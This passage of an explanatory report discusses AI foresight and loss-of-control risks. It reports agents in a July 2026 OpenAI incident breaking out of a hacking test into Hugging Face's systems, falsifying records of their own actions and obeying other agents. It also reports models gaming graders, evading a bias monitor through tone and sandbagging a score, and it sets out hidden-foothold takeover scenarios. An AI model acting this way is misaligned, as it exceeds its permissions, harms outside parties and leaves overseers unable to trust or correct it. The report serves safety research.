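| 0.9 | 1.2b | 8.8 | 7.2 |
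| 0.5 | 0.000002b | 2 | About 1 million |

If γ is 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile for the system if it raises its earnings by 22 per cent, but if γ is 0.5, the increase would have to be about a million times the system's ordinary earnings.

A short horizon gives much less protection against a faster system. If seizing the resources took three steps instead of 20, even with γ at 0.5 the extra income would only have to be seven times ordinary earnings to make the seizure worthwhile. Carlsmith likewise says that how short a horizon has to be for safety depends on what a system can do in that time.

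He sees two further problems with relying on short horizons. First, people want help with long tasks, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, so companies will want AI that can pursue distant objectives. Second, developers have little direct control over the objectives that training produces, and training on tasks with many steps seems likely to lengthen the AI's horizon. Grace is less worried because people often have goals for the next few years but rarely for the next hundred, so there is less demand for AI with very distant goals. Her point is weaker if an AI would need only a few years to take power.

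### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to shorten the horizon over which developers train an agent. Its name, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards at any later point in the task. Under MONA, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it, the algorithm looks only at

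immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model, but has to judge the action without seeing its results. An agent can still learn to take the first step of a long project, as long as the overseer can see why that step would help. Much of the foresight comes from the overseer.

The team compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, each of which offered a way to cheat over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests, even if they weren't thorough, and for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers kept back. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but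 wrote better programs.

In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the new version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's requested loan as small relative to her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it stressed how little she had left after expenses. The monitor hardly ever objected, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

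In the last task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. The longer an agent's horizon, the more likely it was to learn to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for double the reward. A fully short-sighted agent pushed in only one box, as intended, provided that the overseer's approval was accurate enough to guide it.

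These experiments are good evidence that a shorter training horizon can remove the incentive for some schemes. They also show that some schemes require little foresight. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so a model could learn to evade a monitor from a reward that came one step later. The model didn't have to plan the evasion, because the training algorithm linked the wording in the first step to the reward in the second.

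MONA has drawbacks. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

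The source of approval matters too. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The cheating returned because the agent learned to influence the copy through tone.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the perfect overseer in the grid task with one that had learned from examples:

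| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Agents with so little training seldom manage to do anything, so they would seldom cheat even if the overseer were unsafe.

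### Poor planners on many fronts

The first AI agents capable of serious harm may be bad at planning. An army needs a plan simple enough for thousands of people to follow, such as landing on a particular stretch of coast, but copies of an agent could attempt a thousand break-ins, frauds and persuasion campaigns at once without a common strategy.

Making many attempts at once can partly make up for poor plans. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and a one in 100 chance of alerting the authorities. If the agent makes its attempts one at a time and has to stop when it alerts them, it has only about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before it is stopped. If it makes 1,000 attempts at once, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success before anyone can react.

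However, the authorities would almost certainly notice a thousand simultaneous attempts. The agent might by then have taken over a server or some bank accounts, but its opponents would know about it, and a poor planner would be badly prepared for their response. Within minutes, Slammer infected nearly every machine it could reach, but it gained no lasting control of them.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, replies that people may respond badly even to obvious warnings. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) At OpenAI, a bug once reversed a model's reward, which trained it to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. An AI agent began deleting the emails of an alignment director at Meta and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. Kendiukhov expects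 governments and companies to play down early warnings, and some people to help dangerous AI systems openly because they find it exciting or profitable.

His examples show that people can be careless and slow, but in both cases they noticed the problem and still had the means to stop it. Human incompetence makes it easier for an agent that plans poorly to do damage. To gain lasting control, though, the agent would need people to make a long series of mistakes, and a first disaster might make them more careful.

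### Habits that training keeps

Developers could also unintentionally produce AI systems that accumulate influence. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two forms this might take.

One of Christiano's scenarios for loss of human control requires little foresight from any AI system. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but poorly for helping Bob decide whether that vote would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects AI to make trial and error much more powerful, so that measurable goals increasingly determine what happens. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might increase profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to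 understand, and they would have to rely on more trial and error to correct it.

The other form involves AI systems that seek influence. Training might keep a policy (a way of behaving) that seeks influence, because scoring well helps it gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. Because training changes a policy gradually, the system might learn the intended goal before it became sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if an influence-seeking policy did survive, testing for trustworthiness could make things worse by favouring policies that are good at seeming trustworthy. He thinks people can suppress such policies only while they or their automated checks understand more than the systems being checked.

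Christiano's influence-seekers understand the world in detail and see where a good score could lead, so they have considerable foresight. A habit that raises scores could also spread without foresight. Suppose an agent completes 92 per cent of its tasks when it asks for more access than it needs, and 90 per cent when it doesn't. Training on those results will tend to strengthen the habit of asking, even if the agent never considers what else it could do with the access. If the company seldom withdraws permissions, the agent may eventually be able to reach most of the company's systems. Score-seeking, which means trying to get a high score on the current task whatever the instructions say, could take hold in the same way.

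But a habit without a plan often stops working when conditions change. Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but nobody should expect it to find new ways to do so in unfamiliar circumstances. If the company made all permissions expire every night, an agent that asked for access only out of habit might not find a way around the change.

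This objection applies more to a list of reflexes than to a large AI model, which can often apply what it has learned in new situations. Developers might also keep training the agent after the rules changed and teach it a new habit that worked. Repeated training could supply some of the adaptability the agent lacked, as natural selection does for microbes.

A system's habits can also be dangerous when they fail in unfamiliar conditions. Christiano describes a war, natural disaster or cyberattack that makes several automated systems malfunction, which worsens the crisis and causes others to malfunction too. He thinks this would differ from an ordinary accident because people would afterwards face influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. Systems that had only habits could cause the same cascade of failures, but they would be less able to stop people from repairing the damage.

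### Functions handed over one at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A more important reason, they argue, is that these institutions need human work. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, equals about 70 per cent of output. Governments also depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

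If AI did most of this work, institutions could neglect people with much less harm to themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

People could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A hospital might give its scheduling to an AI system to save money, then stop training human schedulers. Five years later, none of its staff can do the job. The managers were planning for the next budget, and the AI system was scheduling only next week's operations. Organisations that keep people in charge may lose ground to competitors that don't, much as Hendrycks expects careful companies to lose to careless ones. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, and so become dependent on it sooner.

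Attempts to protect people in one part of society could weaken them in another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens who lived on those payments would have less power over the government than citizens whose taxes paid for it, and the companies could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

People might eventually be unable to regain control. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would then have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

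The best reason to doubt this argument is that these institutions would still contain people who could look ahead. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reasons to agree on limits. A slow change would also give them time to respond. The essay argues that a small group is more likely to end up with most of the power, because people would still own the companies and collect the profits. It estimates that, if developers had solved the technical problem of aligning AI, the disempowerment of everyone would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

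Whether these leaders would cooperate depends on how far ahead they plan. Suppose two rivals decide each year whether to limit what they hand over to AI. If both hold back, each gains 3 a year. If one breaks the agreement, that leader gains 5 in the first year, but then both abandon the limits and gain only 1 a year. Holding back is the better choice only if a leader values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. A chief executive who expects to leave soon might value them less. Agreement would be harder with many competitors who could break the limits in secret.

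The same essay also describes how foresight might fail. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies and several rival powers compete, and most people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. A minority insists on truthful advice but is less willing to use AI, so it loses wealth and influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios include feedback that increases the risk but leave out the conflict and organised opposition that could reduce it. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe their bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore disrupt society before the technology does.

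Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but resistance doesn't always restore control. Its success depends largely on timing, because a strike is powerful only while employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Foresight would therefore help people most if they acted on it while institutions still depended on their work.

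### Seizing control, keeping it and causing a catastrophe

Seizing control from people who resist usually takes a lot of foresight, because the AI has to prepare for their response. It could succeed with less foresight if it acted too quickly for them to respond, or if human allies did the planning. It wouldn't have to seize control at all if people handed it over voluntarily.

Keeping control may take less foresight. Carlsmith notes that a system with a short horizon is more likely to give up power after using it, so it might not try to stay in charge. But people who had come to depend on the system might be unable to remove it. If they could do without it and kept trying new ways to remove it, the system would have to anticipate those attempts or belong to a population that could adapt to them through selection.

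Causing a catastrophe can take very little foresight. Carlsmith warns that even a narrowly specialized AI could be dangerous, for example if it were very good at designing viruses. If a terrorist asked it for help, the terrorist would supply the longer plan, so the AI wouldn't have to plan beyond the end of its task.

A catastrophe caused by AI might even end AI's own influence. One reader of Kendiukhov's essay points out that AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and much else. A disaster caused by mediocre AI could destroy enough of these to halt AI development but leave many people alive.

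## What did AI agents that pursued a test score do in July 2026?

The best-documented case of AI agents with a strong drive and a narrow aim is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a hacking test tried for days to pass by cheating. Along the way, they left their test environment and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to do this.

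Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details and set the dates they could examine, which ended on 13 July, six days before the security alert that led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was under way (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

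### A test with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one describes a flaw in a piece of software, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof of success. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be beaten in the intended way. They didn't plan this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to exploit.

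OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used this message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

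Most of the activity came from agents working on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. They had found a shortcut to the correct flags within hours, but the test's published description had led them to expect a second check on how they obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to get past the check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about it.

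### OpenAI's four causes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and goals that agents adopted from one another.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around their tasks, and that training had reinforced this behavior. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, briefly considered whether copying the original was allowed, then copied it and received a high reward.

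The agents also rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked. The incident mainly involved agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

The communication probably came from training in teamwork. OpenAI trains some agents to work in groups, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents that had no tools for communicating. Typically, one agent left a note for itself, and another found the note and inferred that agents could leave messages for each other there. Ants coordinate similarly by following each other's scent trails.

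Finally, agents accepted instructions from each other too readily. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover that. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

Unauthorised communication made the other causes far more harmful because it made a single agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. Without it, thousands of persistent agents would mostly have failed separately.

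People also missed chances to stop the agents. OpenAI had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, some staff had seen an agent using an earlier message board, but the leaders who dealt with a system failure in early July didn't understand how much that mattered. Repairs after the failure happened to erase that board, but new agents built another within days because the models' trained habits hadn't changed.

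### What the agents were after

METR had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing systems or login details | 66 |
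| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row is a small example of instrumental convergence. Two thirds of these agents were generally interested in gaining access to more systems, although each was only asked to retrieve a flag. OpenAI found that some had stopped considering their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

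Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some thought it unethical, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it thought this would manipulate a real person. METR's search of about 1,300 records of agents' work found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

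These figures are approximate. The records were so long that METR's team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and that model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The team found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they didn't have time to check the table's classifications closely. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what led to its actions.

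### Were the agents short-sighted?

On one reading of the incident, the agents hardly looked ahead. METR describes their attempts to get past security checks as "fairly myopic", because they mostly dealt with whatever blocked the next step. They made little effort to hide from people, and in early July agents had used one of OpenAI's systems so heavily that it stopped working. Many joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help them. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

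The other reading is that the agents were planning well beyond a single step. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. The newcomer then divided several lines of research among hundreds of agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

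The experiments on the scorer are the best evidence of planning. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could watch the scorer work. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped running. They risked failing their own tasks to do this, and they couldn't use what the others learned. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. One volunteer wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It still had a very large budget but thought it was already certain to fail the check.

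Suppose a volunteer gives up a 2 per cent chance of passing its own task to run an experiment that has a 1 per cent chance of showing 300 other agents how to pass. This raises the expected number of passes from 0.02 to 3, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer.

Neither short-sightedness alone nor a simple wish for a high score therefore explains how these agents behaved. Schoen, who has studied score-seeking in earlier OpenAI models, thinks the cases where agents didn't act like lone score-seekers are the most important thing to investigate next. Their cooperation may have been a habit from team training, which would require no foresight. But an agent does need foresight to design an experiment whose result arrives after its own run ends, because it has to choose an action for its later consequences.

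The agents planned several days ahead, and in some cases past the end of their own runs, but METR found no sign that they were working toward anything beyond the test and the group taking it. Their foresight was also limited by the accuracy of their information. A mistaken belief about the scorer misdirected hundreds of agents, and planning made the consequences worse.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

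The agents on the board accumulated techniques much as Boyd and colleagues think human societies do, but within days. METR traced one example, the personal mailbox. An agent set one up on 9 July, and no other agent ever used it. About five hours later a second agent set up its own, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. Its mailbox received a dozen messages by the following day. After another eight hours a similar one appeared, and within seven minutes a different agent had copied the design.

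Less innocent techniques also spread. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, and METR found at least 96 that did so over the whole period. All the cases it found were minor tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to deceive the automatic scorer and seldom thought about human readers, but the falsified records could have misled people too.

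METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even one that ran for a very long time. The group was still far from well run. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and confidently predicted system resets that never came. Most of them were looking for a general method of fooling the scorer, but they never found one in the period METR studied.

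### Do other models chase scores?

A single incident, mostly involving one unreleased model, can't show how common this drive is. METR notes reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Experiments can provide more evidence about the cause of the drive.

A model that pursues the task and one that pursues the grader's approval are normally hard to tell apart, because they behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose whether to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a task.

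The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded, and mostly dishonest when it had learned that it wouldn't be. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests where the choice was trivial, such as which style of quotation mark the grader favoured. When the documents instead set users' preferences against those of OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed much less over the training run. In a separate experiment, training an open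 model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward what the grader favoured from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that training by reward can strengthen score-seeking, but not that it always will. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. This was a short course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but whether the effect appears may well depend on the model and how much training it has had. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get.

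Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker only if it represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. By that standard, reward-seeking already involves some foresight. They cite a case in which an Anthropic model obtained the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Why varied training might favour score-seeking

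*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation, based on a simple mathematical model. Working out what the grader will reward earns rewards on every kind of task, so the more varied the training, the greater its advantage over a trick that works on only one kind.

Suppose a model uses a narrow trick in 1 per cent of its attempts and thinks about the grader in 0.01 per cent. Over 10,000 rounds of training, each round in which a strategy is useful makes it 0.1 per cent more common relative to ordinary attempts. If every round uses the kind of task on which the trick works, both strategies grow equally fast, and the trick ends up in almost 99 per cent of attempts and thinking about the grader in about 1 per cent. If the rounds are split among 100 kinds of task and the trick works on only one, it hardly grows relative to ordinary attempts. Thinking about the grader is useful on all of them, so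 it reaches about 69 per cent, although it started out a hundred times rarer than the trick.

This is the replicator equation applied to habits inside one model instead of variants in a population. It can favor a score-seeker even if the developers don't intend to create one and the training algorithm has no goals. Real training is more complicated because a strategy may help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Such measurements could show which parts of a training run teach a model to cheat, so that developers could change those parts before the model is finished.

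### Do AI systems fail in a consistent direction?

There is also evidence that AI failures are often too erratic to amount to the pursuit of any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the inconsistent part. Suppose an agent should pay a bill of £100. If it pays £120 every time, its squared error is 400, all of it bias. If it pays £80 half the time and £120 the other half, its squared error is still 400, but its average payment is correct, so all of the error is variance. The agent that always overpays behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the other is merely unreliable.

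Hägele and colleagues gave several models the same tasks at least 30 times each, including science questions, programming jobs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same task. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but about as erratic or more so on the hardest. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

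This finding can be reconciled with the behavior of the July agents, even though they reasoned for a very long time and 97 of the 100 in METR's sample had the same motive. Hägele and colleagues used tasks where the score matched what people wanted, and they warn that bias could dominate where it doesn't. On an impossible task, the only way to score is to cheat, so the scoring biases every agent toward cheating. Hägele and colleagues also tested models from 2025, which were much weaker than the ones in the incident.

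Communication may have made the group more consistent than its members. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If three quarters of an agent's error is variance, bias makes up about 91 per cent of the error that remains after averaging 30 independent answers. The agents on the board didn't average their answers, but they did repeat each other's experiments and correct some false claims. Nobody has measured how much this helped them, but the possibility that it did is a reason not to assume that erratic agents will stay erratic in large groups.

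### Could score-seeking lead to a loss of control?

Safety researchers disagree about how much the incident should worry people. Some find it fairly reassuring because the agents were focused on one test and had no lasting agenda, so they had little reason to behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity. Score-seeking agents might even report each other's cheating if doing so raised their own scores.

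Others accept this description but still think the danger is serious. Their most direct argument is that a sufficiently capable score-seeker could secure its score by taking control from the people who award it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company when it seemed useful, although OpenAI had presumably never rewarded them for doing that. This suggests that a lack of practice wouldn't stop a more capable system from taking control.

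The better an agent can score without seizing control, the less it gains by trying. An agent that already has a 99 per cent chance of passing can gain at most one percentage point, so any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of failing would lower its expected score. An agent that is otherwise certain to fail can't lower its expected score by trying. A score-seeker with an easy honest route to a good score should therefore be much less dangerous than one with an impossible task, unless it is so capable that seizing control would be almost free of risk. The score also gives an agent little reason to control anything after the test ends.

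A less direct danger is that companies will rely on such systems for safety research. A score-seeker would produce work that looked good to whoever graded it. If people couldn't tell whether the work was sound or merely convincing, they might trust it and build much more powerful systems. This could happen without the score-seeker planning to take over, and it would be hard to detect because the work would pass its checks.

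In the most alarming scenario, a group of agents like the one in July would start by keeping a hidden foothold inside an AI company. It would weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as the company trained them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Early in 2026, METR judged that agents could not make such a foothold highly robust, but after the incident some researchers expected that agents could keep a lasting one within about six months. Sceptics reply that a foothold in one company still falls far short of power over governments and armies.

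The July agents showed more of the ability required for this scenario than the motive. They coordinated well enough to hand projects from one agent to the next, but they made no serious attempt to hide from people. The best evidence for the pessimists is that some agents drifted from their own tasks to building up the group's access, because a group that values access for its own sake would still want it after the test ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly directed at doing well in training and tests. If that is right, the systems' narrow aims offer some protection for now, though further training could change them.

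### Letting agents give up

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The most direct remedy is to give agents a better option than cheating. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

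Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing and nothing for failing. On an impossible task, any cheat with some chance of working is better than honest failure. If the agent also earns half a point for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and is 90 per cent sure that it is, it can expect 0.45 points from stopping. That is more than it can expect from a cheat with a 20 per cent chance of success, but less than from one with a 60 per cent chance. The reward for stopping therefore works best together with a penalty for cheating. It also has to be given only when the task really is impossible, or agents will give up on tasks that are merely hard.

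That condition is difficult to meet, since even ExploitGym's designers weren't certain which of their tasks were impossible. Developers could get around this in training by including tasks they had broken on purpose. Højmark and colleagues raise a deeper problem, that a score-seeker might learn only that stopping is rewarded in certain situations and remain a score-seeker everywhere else. Even so, an agent that stopped for the sake of its score would not have attacked Hugging Face.

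OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original task over long periods. In its own tests, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software cut its tendency to break into the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. But agents that communicate can undo much of this improvement. If 700 agents would have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and in July hundreds of agents used discoveries that only a few had made.

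Faster human responses would help with the few that remain. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would probably have been quick enough in July. An agent first found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers at about 4.40 in the morning on 11 July, and agents joined the attack fastest between eight and nine. Agents that worked ten times as fast would have reached that peak in about 20 minutes, before the 30-minute limit.
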